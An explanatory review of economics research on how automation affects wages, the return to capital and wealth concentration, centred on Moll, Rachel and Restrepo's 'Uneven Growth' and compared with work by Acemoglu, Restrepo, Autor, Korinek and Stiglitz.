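# Benjamin Moll on automation, returns to capital and inequality, compared with Autor, Acemoglu and Restrepo, and Korinek and Stiglitz

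## The task model of automation and what it says about wages

Automation is technical change that lets capital, meaning machines and software, do tasks that workers used to do. Most economists who study its effect on inequality look at which workers lose tasks to machines and what happens to their wages. Fewer look at the people who own the machines.

Benjamin Moll, a macroeconomist at the London School of Economics, studies inequality, and in particular how large disparities in income and wealth affect the economy as a whole (British Academy, *Professor Benjamin Moll FBA*). His list of papers, *Publications, working papers and work in progress*, includes one on automation, "Uneven Growth", written with Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo and published in *Econometrica* in 2022. Restrepo had already built the task model of automation with Daron Acemoglu of MIT, and "Uneven Growth" extends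 that model.

A task is a unit of work needed to make a product. To make a car, the example in Restrepo's *Automation* (2023), someone or something has to design it, procure the parts, assemble them and weld them. The labor share is the fraction of income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of capital. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labor and capital, so it rises when an economy produces more with the same workers and equipment.

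### Routine tasks and job polarization

Restrepo traces the idea of modeling automation task by task to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), by the MIT labor economist David Autor and his co-authors Levy and Murnane. The paper starts from what computers could do at the time, which was follow explicit rules. A computer could therefore replace a worker in a routine task, whether mental (adding up a payroll) or manual (repeating one movement on a production line). It could not replace people in solving unfamiliar problems or in complex communication, but it made people who did those things more productive.

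*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* found that routine work in the US declined most between 1960 and 2000 in the industries that computerized fastest, and that the shift sped up in the 1970s as computers got cheaper. The paper estimates that the task model can explain 60% of the shift in demand toward college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that came from changes within occupations, which a count of job titles would miss.

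Routine jobs are mostly in the middle of the pay scale. Clerks and machine operators typically earn more than cleaners and less than lawyers, and the rules for their work are easier to write down than the rules for cleaning a cluttered room or arguing a case. If computers take over routine tasks, employment should shrink in the middle and grow at both ends. Goos and Manning (2007), in *Lousy and lovely jobs*, found this pattern, known as job polarization, in Britain from 1975 onward. The older view, that new technology simply favors skilled workers over unskilled ones, does not easily explain a growing share of jobs at the bottom. Goos and Manning thought Autor's account was the better explanation, though not necessarily the only one, and attributed about half of the widening gap between high and middle wages to polarization.

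### How the model works

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, turned this into a general model of production. The tasks in an industry run from N − 1 to N, with those that suit people best at the top end. Capital does every task up to some point I, and workers do the rest. In the simplest version, where each task takes a fixed share of spending, the labor share is N − I. If N is 1 and I is 0.3, workers receive 70% of income.

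Automation raises I. If machines take over another tenth of the tasks, I rises to 0.4 and the labor share falls to 60%. Demand falls for the workers who used to do those tasks, which is called the displacement effect. But firms automate because the machine is cheaper, and the saving lets them produce and sell more. This raises demand for workers in the remaining tasks, which is called the productivity effect.

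The total wage bill equals output (strictly, value added) times the labor share, so when automation lowers the share, the wage bill rises only if output grows enough to more than offset the decline. Suppose output is 100 and labor's share is 70%, so the wage bill is 70. If automation cuts the share to 60%, the wage bill falls to 60 if output stays the same, and to 66 if output rises to 110. Output has to rise by 16.7%, to 116.7, to bring the wage bill back to 70. If output rises further, workers as a whole earn more despite their smaller share. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, place the United States and eleven other industrialized countries in this last category.

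The size of the productivity effect depends on how much the machine saves. Suppose the newly automated tasks made up 10% of costs. A machine that does them 30% more cheaply lowers total costs by 3%. A machine that does them 5% more cheaply lowers total costs by only 0.5% but displaces just as many workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the weaker technologies "so-so" and give the example of automated customer service, which replaced human representatives without, in most people's view, doing the job very well. They conclude that, contrary to a common fear, brilliant machines threaten wages less than mediocre ones, because a brilliant machine creates a large saving that can pay for new demand.

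The same machine can also be so-so in one country and a large improvement in another, because the saving depends on the wages of the workers it replaces. Restrepo's review compares two studies of industrial robots. In the United States, one more robot per thousand workers lowered local wages by 0.8% and the share of people in work by 0.4 percentage points, relative to other regions. In Germany, each robot displaced about two manufacturing jobs, close to the American figure, but total local employment did not fall, because young people found work in business services instead. Restrepo suggests that robots raised productivity more in Germany, which is plausible, but other differences between the two countries could also explain the contrast.

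If technology only automated existing tasks, the labor share would have been falling for two hundred years. In the model, new tasks counteract automation by raising N and putting people back to work in jobs that nobody did before. Nineteenth-century industry created jobs for machinists, conductors and engineers, and computers created jobs in programming and database design. New tasks always raise the labor share. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed.

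They then tried to measure both forces from industry data. They took the part of the change in each industry's labor share that wages and the cost of capital could not explain, and counted a fall as displacement and a rise as new tasks.

| Effect on US labor demand, per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| New tasks | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Productivity growth | +2.4% | +1.54% |
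| Actual growth of the wage bill per person | 2.5% | 1.33% |

For forty years after the war there was plenty of automation, but new tasks offset it almost exactly. After 1987 displacement sped up and the creation of new tasks slowed. The weakness of these estimates is that they are residuals, so anything else that changes an industry's labor share, such as firms gaining the power to charge higher markups, would be counted as displacement or new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge this, and in partial reply show that their measure correlates with direct indicators such as robot use and the number of new job titles.

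### How much of US wage inequality it accounts for

Those figures concern workers as one group. In Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, the same two economists asked which workers lost out. They divided the US workforce into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race and whether people were born in the country, and estimated for each group the share of its tasks that it had lost to automation since 1980. The measure multiplies three numbers for every industry and adds up the results:

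*task displacement of a group = sum over industries of (share of the group's pay earned in the industry) × (how routine the group's jobs there are, relative to the industry average) × (percentage fall in the industry's labor share due to automation)*

If a group earns half its pay in an industry where automation cut the labor share by 20%, and its jobs there are 1.5 times as routine as the average, that industry adds 0.5 × 1.5 × 20%, or 15%, to the group's displacement. To measure automation's effect on the labor share, the authors used the part of each industry's decline predicted by its adoption of robots, dedicated machinery and specialized software. Together, these account for 45% of the variation in labor-share changes across 49 industries.

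The groups that lost the most tasks had the worst wage growth. White American-born men aged 26 to 35 without a high-school degree lost about 25% of their tasks, which is associated with a wage decline of 40% relative to a group that lost none. Displacement alone accounts for 67% of the differences in wage growth between groups from 1980 to 2016. After controls for education, gender and how well people's industries did, it still accounts for 53–55%. The paper's headline range of 50% to 70% is based on these estimates.

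Acemoglu and Restrepo checked whether displacement simply reflected an older disadvantage of the same groups. They compared it with wage growth between 1950 and 1980, before most of the automation in question, and found no clear relationship. Controlling for Chinese imports, declining unions and rising markups did not change the result. These checks make a causal reading quite credible. But the regressions only compare groups with each other, so they cannot show whether automation raised or lowered wages overall.

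In the full model, displaced workers also compete for other people's tasks and push down pay there. Automation accounts for about half of the changes in the wage structure and 80% of the rise in the college premium, the extra pay that goes with a degree. It lowered the real wages of men who had not finished high school by 8.8% but raised TFP by only 3.4% over 36 years. Large losses for some workers alongside a small productivity gain are the pattern expected from so-so automation.

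### Lost wage premiums

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2022 model, every worker earns the competitive market wage. Many real jobs pay more than that, for example because of a union contract or because the employer wants to keep people from quitting. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) added such premiums in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* and found that firms target the jobs that pay them for automation. Suppose a worker could earn $20 an hour elsewhere but has a job that pays $27, and a machine can do the work for $24. The firm saves $3 an hour by automating, but the economy loses $4, because the machine costs $24 and the worker's labor is worth only $20 elsewhere.

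In the data, wages within the groups most exposed to automation fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, among people who were doing well for someone of their background. On average, the lost jobs had paid about 35% more than the workers' alternatives. Automation accounts for 52% of the rise in inequality between groups in this version, which is close to the earlier estimate, and the loss of these premiums contributes 10 percentage points of that. The productivity estimate changes more, because this kind of wasteful automation cancelled 60–90% of the gains, leaving a net TFP increase of between 0.3% and 1.3% since 1980.

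### Two opposite predictions about AI

Past automation mainly affected workers in the middle of the wage distribution. Autor gave a technical explanation, which is that routine tasks are easier to program. Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026), in *Automation and Polarization*, add an economic one. Replacing low-paid workers with machines saves little, but as capital gets cheaper it becomes worthwhile, and automation spreads from the middle of the distribution to the bottom. They apply this reasoning to AI in simulations, treating it as capital that has become good at tasks it could not do before. They predict that AI will raise wage inequality more than another round of 1980–2016-style automation would, and that low-skill workers will be hurt most.

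Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, reach the opposite conclusion. In their model too, AI can automate tasks, but it can also simplify them, which lowers the skill needed to do them. Less skilled workers with AI tools can then compete for jobs that were out of reach before. In their middle scenario for AI progress, the ratio of wages at the 90th percentile to wages at the 10th falls by 24%, and average wages rise by 28%. Simplification causes nearly all of the fall in inequality. Automation has little effect on inequality, but automation and tools that make workers faster together produce most of the rise in average wages.

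The disagreement is mostly about what AI does to a task, and only a little about economics. Althoff and Reichardt can point to experiments in which less skilled workers gained the most from AI assistance, but those workers still had the task, while Acemoglu and Loebbing focus on workers who have lost it. Less skilled workers have also been slower to take up AI. Once Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of adopting it, wage inequality still narrows, with the wage ratio falling by 15%, but the gain in average wages shrinks from 28% to 0.3%.

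### The fixed interest rate

All of this research is about pay. When automation lowers the labor share, some of the economy's income moves to the owners of capital. The wage studies do not measure this shift, and a comparison of hourly wages across 500 groups of workers would not show it.

The wage results also depend on an assumption about capital. In Restrepo's review, firms can get as much capital as they want at a constant cost, which he notes amounts to a constant interest rate in the long run. If competition keeps profits at zero and lenders never receive more than the going rate, the savings from automation all go to wages. In the example above, firms would keep adding machines until output had passed 116.7, however small the saving on each task. So-so automation could still lower the pay of particular groups, but it could not lower the average wage.

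Acemoglu and Loebbing make the same assumption, and warn that the effects on wages are worse when capital becomes more expensive as the economy uses more of it. They cite Moll, Rachel and Restrepo for that case, in which households that own wealth receive part of the gain from automation as a higher return on it.

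## How automation raises the return to wealth in Moll, Rachel and Restrepo

The constant interest rate in most research on automation comes from an assumption about saving. In the standard growth model, known as a representative-household model, all households save as if they were one household that lives forever. This household discounts the future at a fixed yearly rate, ρ (rho). If its wealth earns more than ρ, it keeps saving, and the extra capital pushes the return back down to ρ. In the long run, households will supply any amount of capital at a return of ρ, so technology cannot permanently change that return.

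Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, dropped this assumption. In their model, fortunes do not last.

### Savings that disappear

Households earn wages, save, and all receive the same return on their assets. "Dissipation shocks" hit each household at a constant yearly rate p and wipe out all its savings. The household then starts again from its wages alone. If p is 4.5%, a shock hits each household every 22 years on average.

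The shock stands for events that end fortunes, such as people dying without leaving anything to their children, heirs squandering what they inherit, and businesses failing with the family's savings in them. Population growth has the same effect because new households start without assets. To keep the mathematics simple, Moll and colleagues assume that households lose everything at once. This is too drastic, but their argument only requires that households lose some of their wealth.

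If wealth keeps disappearing, households have to keep rebuilding it by consuming less now to have more later. They will only do that if the return is higher than ρ. The more capital an economy uses relative to labor, the more they have to rebuild and the higher the return has to be, so long-run capital supply slopes upward in the model.

Automation raises firms' demand for capital relative to labor. In the representative-household model, this raises the return until new saving brings it back to ρ. With dissipation shocks, a larger capital stock also means larger losses to make up every year, so the return rises permanently.

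### The formula for the return

The derivation is short if future wages count as a kind of wealth. At a return of 5%, a permanent wage of $40,000 a year is worth $800,000 today. Economists call this human wealth, and Moll and colleagues call the sum of human wealth and assets "effective wealth". Between shocks, a household's effective wealth grows at the rate

*growth rate = (r − ρ) / σ*

where r is the return to wealth and σ (sigma) measures how reluctant people are to shift consumption from one year to another. If σ is 2, each percentage point of return above ρ adds half a point to growth.

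In the baseline model the economy as a whole does not grow, so in the long run the amount that households add to their wealth has to equal the amount they lose to shocks:

*(r − ρ) / σ × (capital + human wealth) = p × capital*

Capital's share of effective wealth is the same as the net capital share, which is the capital share measured after depreciation. Rearranging therefore gives the paper's first main result:

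*r = ρ + pσ × net capital share*

The case without depreciation is simplest, because the net capital share then equals the capital share. With illustrative values of ρ = 4%, p = 4.5% and σ = 2, and a capital share of 34.5%, shocks wipe out 4.5% of capital a year. Capital is 34.5% of effective wealth, so the loss is 1.55% of effective wealth. Households make up this loss only if (r − 4%) / 2 equals 1.55%, which requires a return of about 7.1%. If automation raises the capital share to 43%, close to what happened in the United States between 1980 and 2014, the yearly loss rises to 1.94% and the return to about 7.9%.

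The amount of capital follows from the same numbers, because without depreciation it equals the capital share divided by the return.

| Illustrative values, no depreciation | Capital share 34.5% | Capital share 43% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return with p = 4.5% | 7.1% | 7.9% | +0.8 points |
| Capital in years of output with p = 4.5% | 4.9 | 5.5 | +12.5% |
| Return with p = 0 | 4% | 4% | none |
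| Capital in years of output with p = 0 | 8.6 | 10.8 | +25% |

Setting p to zero, with ρ still at 4%, removes the shocks and gives the representative-household model. The capital share rises by a quarter in both versions, but the increase comes entirely from more capital in the representative-household model, while about half of it comes from a higher payment for each unit of capital when there are shocks.

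This matters for a common objection to blaming automation for the fall in the labor share, which is that firms should then have invested far more than they did. In the paper's baseline simulation, which includes depreciation, the return rises from 6.5% to 7.2% and capital relative to output grows by only 15%. Moll and colleagues chose p so that a one-percentage-point rise in the return would eventually increase the supply of capital by around 50%, so the simulation does not assume that savers respond weakly.

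The formula holds for any technology with constant returns to scale, not just the task model, so anything else that raises the net capital share also raises the return. The result depends much more on how people save. In the model, the rich and the poor save the same fraction of their effective wealth, so a change in who earns what does not affect the supply of capital. Moll and colleagues acknowledge that if high earners actually save more, automation that shifts pay toward them also increases the supply of capital, and the return rises less. The return can even fall, as in one simulation in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), where automation raises productivity and the economy ends up with 63% more capital than it would have without automation. Automation is therefore likely to raise the return if saving does not keep up with the demand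 for capital, but this is not guaranteed.

### How the return makes wealth more concentrated

A higher return would leave wealth inequality unchanged if every household's assets grew faster by the same proportion, as happens in the representative-household model. With dissipation shocks, a higher return increases inequality because households differ in how long they have gone without a shock.

In the example, effective wealth grows by 1.55% a year and doubles in about 45 years. Only 13% of households go that long without a shock. The risk is the same for rich and poor, so among households with the same wage, 13% of those that reach any given level of effective wealth go on to reach twice that level, and 13% of those double it again. A distribution in which the same fraction goes on to double at every level is called a Pareto distribution. In practice, incomes and fortunes at the very top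 follow this pattern quite closely.

When the capital share rises to 43%, wealth doubles in 36 years and 20% of households stay on that path long enough to double their wealth. The difference compounds with each doubling, so the number of households that reach sixteen times their starting wealth rises from 3 in 10,000 to 16 in 10,000.

The tail index measures how concentrated a Pareto distribution is at the top, with higher values meaning more inequality. Here it is the rate at which wealth grows divided by the rate at which shocks arrive. Substituting the formula for the return gives the second main result:

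*tail index = (r − ρ) / (pσ) = net capital share*

In the example, it rises from 0.345 to 0.43. If everyone earned the same wage, the income share of the richest 1% would rise by almost half, from 4.9% to 7.2%, and the share of the richest 0.1% would rise by 80%. Wages also matter because they determine where a household starts after a shock. Automation can therefore widen the distribution at both ends, by lowering the starting point of displaced workers and making fortunes that no shock has interrupted grow faster.

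Oddly, p and σ drop out of the second formula. If shocks are very rare, automation hardly raises the return, but fortunes also last much longer, and in the no-depreciation case the tail index ends up at the same value. A small rise in the return therefore doesn't prove that the long-run effect on inequality is small, although that effect may take a very long time to develop fully.

### The older argument of Meade and Piketty

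There is a simpler reason to expect a larger capital share to increase inequality, which is that capital is more unequally owned than the ability to work. The British economist James Meade made this argument in lectures in Stockholm in 1964. A group's share of total income is

*(capital share × group's share of capital income) + (labor share × group's share of labor income)*

Meade (1964), in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, estimated that the richest 5% of people in the United Kingdom received 66% of all property income in 1959 but only 17% of all earnings. With a labor share of 85%, they had 24% of total income. If everyone's share of each kind of income stayed the same but automation cut the labor share to 75%, they would have 29%. Meade thought automation could eventually turn Britain into a country of a few enormously rich owners and a poor majority who worked as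 their "butlers, footmen, kitchen maids, and other hangers-on".

Thomas Piketty made the same argument in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014). The arithmetic is correct, but Moll and colleagues show that the effect is small for the United States. In 1980, the top 1% of earners received 15.3% of capital income and 8.3% of labor income. Because of this 7-point gap, moving one point of national income from labor to capital adds only 0.07 points to their share of total income. Even an eight-point shift would add less than 0.6 points, whereas their share rose from 10% to 20% between 1980 and 2012.

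In Meade's figures for Britain, the top 1% had 47% of property income and 6% of earnings, so each percentage point of income that shifted from earnings to property would have added about 0.4 points to their share, six times as much as in the United States in 1980. The effect depends on how concentrated capital income already is. Meade's calculation takes that concentration as given, but in "Uneven Growth" automation increases it. The higher return lets the luckiest households pull further ahead, so the top 1% end up with a larger fraction of all capital income.

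### Safe bonds and risky capital

The baseline model differs from US data in two ways. With realistic depreciation, the net capital share is only about 0.2, while the actual tail index of top incomes is around 0.7. The model also has only one return, although interest on safe government bonds has fallen for decades while the return on business capital has not.

Moll and colleagues therefore added a second asset. In the extended model, everyone can hold safe bonds, but only about 6.6% of households, called investors, can own business capital. Its returns are risky and vary by chance from one investor to another, so investors hold it only if it pays more than bonds on average. They can borrow from everyone else to buy more of it.

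Wealth at the top then depends on what investors earn on their whole portfolio. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo estimate that for every dollar of their own, investors hold about $1.30 of business capital and owe 30 cents. Suppose capital pays 6.5% and the safe rate, which investors pay on their debt, is 5%. This is close to the model's starting point in 1980. The investor earns 1.3 × 6.5% and pays 0.3 × 5%, which leaves 6.95%. If the safe rate falls to 3% and capital still pays 6.5%, the investor's return rises to 7.55%, because borrowing has become cheaper. For an investor with no bonds and no debt, the safe rate would make no difference. Large fortunes can therefore grow faster while the safe rate falls, and the fall can even contribute to their growth.

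The extended economy also grows, at a rate g, so a fortune has to grow faster than g to pull away from average incomes. Moll and colleagues measure this with the return gap:

*return gap = return to investors' wealth − ρ − σg*

Each year, investors' wealth outgrows the economy by the gap divided by σ, in percentage points. If σ is 1 and ρ is zero, the return gap is Piketty's r − g, the return to wealth minus the growth rate, which he considered the main force behind the concentration of wealth. Piketty attributed a larger r − g to lower taxes and slower growth, and Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2020) add technology as a cause in their slides *Uneven Growth*.

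Risky capital also solves the problem of the low tail index. In the baseline model, a household can get rich only by avoiding shocks for a very long time. In the extended version, some investors reach the top quickly through a run of high returns, which makes the top much more unequal. This kind of random growth has become a standard way to model fortunes, and *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) bases its account of wealth concentration on it.

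### The results for 1980–2014

Moll and colleagues then asked what automation alone would have done to American incomes. They assumed automation caused the entire fall in the labor share between 1980 and 2014, when the capital share rose from 34.5% to 42.8%. They divided workers into 100 groups by wage and assigned more automation to the groups that earned more of their pay in routine jobs. They also assumed that machines did the automated tasks 30% more cheaply than people, and they kept everything else as it was in 1980.

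The return gap rises from 4 to 5.2 percentage points. With σ = 2, investors' wealth then grows 2.6 points a year faster than the economy, up from 2. Over thirty years, a fortune not hit by a shock grows to about 2.2 times its initial size relative to the economy, compared with 1.8 times before.

In the model, the tail index of income rises from 0.54 to 0.65. Only the increase is a finding, because Moll, Rachel and Restrepo chose the riskiness of capital and the number of investors to match the starting value. Most of the increase, from 0.54 to 0.63, comes from the higher return. The rest comes from investors taking more risk, because automation widens the gap between the returns on capital and bonds. The total increase is about 75% of the observed rise in top inequality according to the paper's introduction, and roughly 70% according to a later section. The lower figure fits the paper's estimate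 that the actual index reached 0.7 in 2007.

That is a large share for one cause, and it depends on the assumption that automation explains all of the decline in the labor share. In this model, higher markups or lower taxes on capital would have the same effect on the top of the distribution if they raised capital's after-tax share of income by the same amount. Economists therefore cannot tell from the top of the distribution which of the three was responsible.

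The table shows how total income, from work and wealth together, changes between the old and new long-run positions.

| Position in the income distribution | Change in total income |
|---|---|
| Below the median | −5% to −10% |
| 50th to 80th percentile | roughly none |
| Between the top 1% and the top 0.5% | about +20% |
| Top 0.1% | about +55% |

Falling wages cause the losses in the bottom half. Everyone gains something from higher returns, but these households own little, and what they own is in bonds, whose return hardly rises. At the very top, almost all of the gain is capital income. Wages contribute little there, or even reduce the gain, although automation raises the pay of the best-paid workers. This is because more of the people at the top are now investors with ordinary wages and very large fortunes.

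Moll and colleagues also simulated the same automation in the representative-household model, starting from the same distribution of wages and wealth. Incomes rose by 10% to 18% at every level.

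## Whether workers or capital owners receive the productivity gains

When automation lets an economy produce more with the same labor and equipment, the extra income goes either to workers or to the owners of capital. Moll and colleagues write this split as an identity, which holds in any competitive economy with constant returns to scale:

*TFP growth = (labor share × growth in average wages) + (capital share × growth in the rental rate)*

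The rental rate is a firm's cost of using a dollar's worth of capital for a year. It equals the return to wealth plus depreciation, so a return of 6.5% and depreciation of 5% give a rental rate of 11.5%.

Suppose output is $100 and owners rent out $300 of capital at 11.5%, so they receive $34.50 and workers receive $65.50. Automation then raises TFP by 2.5%, so the same inputs produce $102.50. If the rental rate stays at 11.5%, owners still receive $34.50 and workers receive $68, 3.8% more than before. If the rate rises to 12.5%, owners receive $37.50 and workers receive $65, 0.8% less than before. Firms may also install more capital, but in a competitive market the new capital earns only what it adds to output, so it doesn't reduce workers' income.

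| Change in average wages | Rental rate unchanged | Up 0.5 points | Up 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP gain of 2.5% | +3.8% | +1.5% | −0.8% |
| TFP gain of 5% | +7.6% | +5.3% | +3.1% |

This first-order calculation holds the capital share at its starting level, and the simulations in "Uneven Growth" give somewhat different numbers. But it shows that when the productivity gain is small, a small rise in the rental rate can keep workers from receiving any of it. If TFP rises by 2.5%, owners receive the whole gain if the rental rate rises by just 0.83 percentage points. If automation saves a lot, both workers and owners can gain.

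### The argument that average wages must rise

In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2019) argue that new technology is unlikely to lower the wages of all workers. They also argue that it will raise average wages if investment goods, such as machines, get cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they appear to do in the data. They think most gloomy predictions leave out the productivity effect, including the jobs created elsewhere when customers spend the money they save from lower prices.

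The working-paper version, Caselli and Manning's *Robot Arithmetic* (2017), explains why capital owners cannot keep the gain. If new machines get cheaper, the return on existing ones must fall, and any additional machines earn only what they add to output. Whatever is left goes to labor. Some groups of workers can still lose, but at least one must gain. If people can move freely between occupations, so that pay differences only compensate for training and unpleasant work, every group gains.

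These results assume constant returns to scale, perfect competition and a constant interest rate (that is, a perfectly elastic supply of capital). Caselli and Manning say that wages can fall if technology raises the interest rate.

The argument is older than their paper. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) found it in a 1965 book by Herbert Simon, who had wondered why machines put horses out of work but not people. Simon saw the same exception, that new technology could lower wages only by "creating a scarcity of capital and pushing interest rates sharply upward". Moll replied in the comments that "we break this result by introducing a less-than-perfectly elastic capital supply".

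Both sides accept the same algebra but disagree about savers. Simon's word "sharply" is too strong, because less than one percentage point is enough when the productivity gain is small.

### Wages in "Uneven Growth"

In Moll and colleagues' baseline simulation of automation since 1980, output rises by 11% and the ratio of capital to output by 15%, so the capital stock grows by about 28%. But the labor share falls from 65.5% to about 57%, and output would have to rise by roughly 15% to offset that. Mean wages are 3% lower in 2020 than they would have been without the automation, and 1% lower in the long run.

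The return rises by 0.7 points in this simulation, which by the simple arithmetic above would imply a wage gain of 0.6%. Workers do worse in the simulation because the capital share grows along the way, so each increase in the rental rate lowers wages by more. More expensive capital also reduces what firms save by automating. Whether average wages rise or fall slightly matters less than how far they fall short of the gain of close to 4% that workers would have had with a perfectly elastic supply of capital.

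In the extended model with safe bonds and risky capital, average wages hardly move, but wages fall for everyone below the 80th percentile. Workers at the 25th percentile lose 10%, while those at the 95th gain 7%. These figures isolate the effect of automation, whereas actual American wages also reflect everything else that changed after 1980.

The result for average wages depends on the assumption that machines do the automated tasks 30% more cheaply than people, which is in line with studies of industrial robots. Better machines would leave more for workers. Moll and colleagues therefore show that automation can lower average wages in the long run, which the older models ruled out, but not that it always will.

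### Machines that replace workers completely

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, study a more extreme technology, a machine that can do anything a worker can. They describe two ways AI can lead to inequality.

Innovation affects the distribution of income in two ways. First, patents, secrecy and rare skills let inventors charge more than their inventions cost them. Even if anyone can compete to invent, so that expected profits are zero, a few people win huge amounts and most get little. Second, inventions change the prices of labor and capital, which also affects people who had nothing to do with the invention.

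In their model of this second route, output depends on capital and on total labor, which is the number of human workers plus machine workers. Suppose 1,000 people earn $50,000 each, and someone adds one machine worker that lowers the wage by $15. The machine earns its owner about $50,000, which is what it adds to output. The 1,000 people together lose $15,000 a year, and the owners of the buildings and equipment that all of them use gain exactly that amount. These owners did nothing to earn the gain, which arises because their property is now slightly scarcer relative to labor.

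In the long run, investors build more of whatever has become scarce. If capital grows as fast as the total of human and machine labor, the human wage returns to its old level. Human workers' share of income still shrinks toward zero, because machines do a growing share of the work.

But if production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land, then land limits growth, landowners receive all the gains, and real wages fall. Korinek and Stiglitz add that scarce land can hurt workers even if factories don't need it, because workers will have to bid for somewhere to live against people who have become much richer.

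Korinek, Stiglitz and Moll agree that total income can rise while workers lose, and that the gains go to the owners of whatever is scarce, but they disagree about what stays scarce. In Korinek and Stiglitz's long run, saving brings the return on capital back to the level that savers require, so capital owners as such have no lasting advantage, though landowners and innovators may. In "Uneven Growth", which has no land, capital itself stays scarce and more expensive because households keep losing their fortunes and having to rebuild them.

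Korinek and Stiglitz mostly compare groups such as workers and innovators, whereas in "Uneven Growth" every household earns a wage and can own assets. The latter model can therefore describe how a few workers become rich and why many people at the top have both high pay and large investments.

By late 2025, Korinek was putting more emphasis on timing. As long as some important tasks need people, automating the others makes human work more valuable, and wages can rise for a long time. Once only a few such tasks remain, too many workers compete for them and wages collapse. In one of Korinek's simulations, this happens when about 80% of tasks are automated. The threshold depends on the chosen parameters, but the pattern means that rising wages in the early years of AI would not be good evidence about wages in later years.

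### Autor and Kausik's estimate

Autor and Kausik are much more optimistic. Because automation lowers the labor share but raises output, there can be a labor share at which the average wage is highest. Their theorem states that this share depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. In the simplest case of the formula they use,

*output per hour = A × k^(1 − λ)*

where A is TFP, k is capital per hour and λ (lambda) is the labor share. The wage is then highest when λ equals 1 divided by the natural logarithm of k. The more capital there is per hour, the lower the labor share that is best for wages.

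Autor and Kausik applied a more flexible version to their twelve countries, including the United States, and concluded that the labor share is above its best level in all of them. A 1% fall in the American labor share, for example from 62% to 61.4%, would raise wages by 2.4%. They estimate that the falling labor share accounted for about 16% of US wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In the other countries as a group, the labor share rose slightly from 1995 to 2021, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6%.

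These calculations hold capital per hour fixed and count the effect of additional capital separately, while Moll and colleagues let saving adjust. This makes the disagreement more surprising, because a fixed capital stock should be the worst case for workers. If capital cannot grow at all, automation should raise its rental rate the most. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) also find in *The Race Between Man and Machine* that automation may reduce wages when capital is fixed.

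The difference comes from how much extra output each side expects. For wages to rise by 2.4% while the labor share falls by 1%, output has to rise by 3.4% with no additional capital or labor. In "Uneven Growth", automation lowers the labor share by about 13% and raises total factor productivity by 2.5%, or about 0.2% for each 1% fall in the share.

A more basic problem is that the estimate depends on the units used to measure capital. The American figure of 2.4% implies capital of about $180 per hour of work, if the labor share is about 62%. The logarithm of 180 is 5.2. Measured in thousands of dollars, the same capital is 0.18 per hour, and the logarithm of 0.18 is −1.7. If the rest of the formula stays the same, the change of units alone means that a 1% fall in the labor share *lowers* wages by about 2%.

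Refitting the formula to the rescaled data would change its one remaining parameter, but that parameter would have to be about a hundred times larger to restore the original sign. The formula compares economies with different labor shares while holding A constant, but what counts as "the same A" depends on the units of k. The 16% figure is therefore weak evidence that automation raised American wages. The theorem is mathematically correct, but to apply it, economists need a separate estimate of how much output automation adds, which they were already disputing.

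Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets. They expect a falling labor share to lower wages directly if its cause is market power.

### How much capital savers will supply

Moll and colleagues assume that each extra percentage point of return leads people to accumulate 50% more capital. American capital was worth about three years of output in 1980, so a one-point rise would mean additional savings worth a year and a half of output. They call the assumption conservative because much of the evidence suggests that savers respond less, in which case owners would receive even more of the gain.

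No single estimate deserves much confidence, because saving takes decades to adjust fully, and taxes, population and growth also change over that time. Perfectly elastic supply is still harder to defend than upward-sloping supply, because it requires households to supply any amount of capital without a higher return. Models in which people save for retirement, or in case they lose income, also produce an upward-sloping supply of capital. In the simulation, capital rises 15% relative to output, compared with the 25% that perfectly elastic supply would imply. The 15% rise is within the range that Moll and colleagues find in US data. This fits their view but is only a loose check, since other forces also affected investment.

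Paul Krugman argued in October 2026 that AI investment is crowding out other investment. We would expect this if data centers and other projects compete for limited saving and drive up the cost of capital. But the return on capital rises at first even if the long-run supply of capital is perfectly elastic, so crowding out doesn't settle the models' disagreement, which is only about whether the return is still higher after saving has caught up.

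The short run may last long enough to matter to workers. Korinek and Stiglitz cite research in which the rest of the capital stock takes decades to adjust to a major labor-saving technology, and demand for human labor typically falls in the meantime.

### Taxes and compensation

If average wages rise, workers who gain can compensate workers who lose. Caselli and Manning point out that a government could do this by taxing only labor income, without taxing robots. This doesn't work if average wages fall, as they do in Moll and colleagues' baseline simulation, because the workers who gain then gain less in total than the others lose. At least part of the compensation has to come from capital in that case.

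Korinek and Stiglitz defend such transfers on grounds of efficiency as well as fairness. People who didn't yet know whether they would become workers or innovators would want insurance against losing out. Nobody sells that insurance, so redistribution serves as a substitute. If redistribution costs nothing and markets otherwise work well, new technology can always make everyone better off. If redistribution is costly enough, compensating workers may be impossible, and it is then rational for them to oppose the technology.

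Markets that work badly can make the outcome even worse. Korinek and Stiglitz offer one interpretation of the Great Depression in which better farming methods drove down crop prices, farmers could not afford to move to the cities, and city workers lost their rural customers.

Land is the easiest thing to tax because taxing it does not reduce its supply. Windfalls on existing capital are similar in principle, although a government would have to distinguish old capital from new. A continuing tax on all capital can also compensate workers, but in Korinek and Stiglitz's model this only works if the supply of capital is not too elastic. In "Uneven Growth", the less savers respond to the return on capital, the more capital owners gain from automation. A weaker response also makes that gain easier to tax. At the elasticity Moll and colleagues assume, a tax that lowered the after-tax return by one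 percentage point could eventually reduce the supply of capital by up to half, so the scope for such a tax may be limited.

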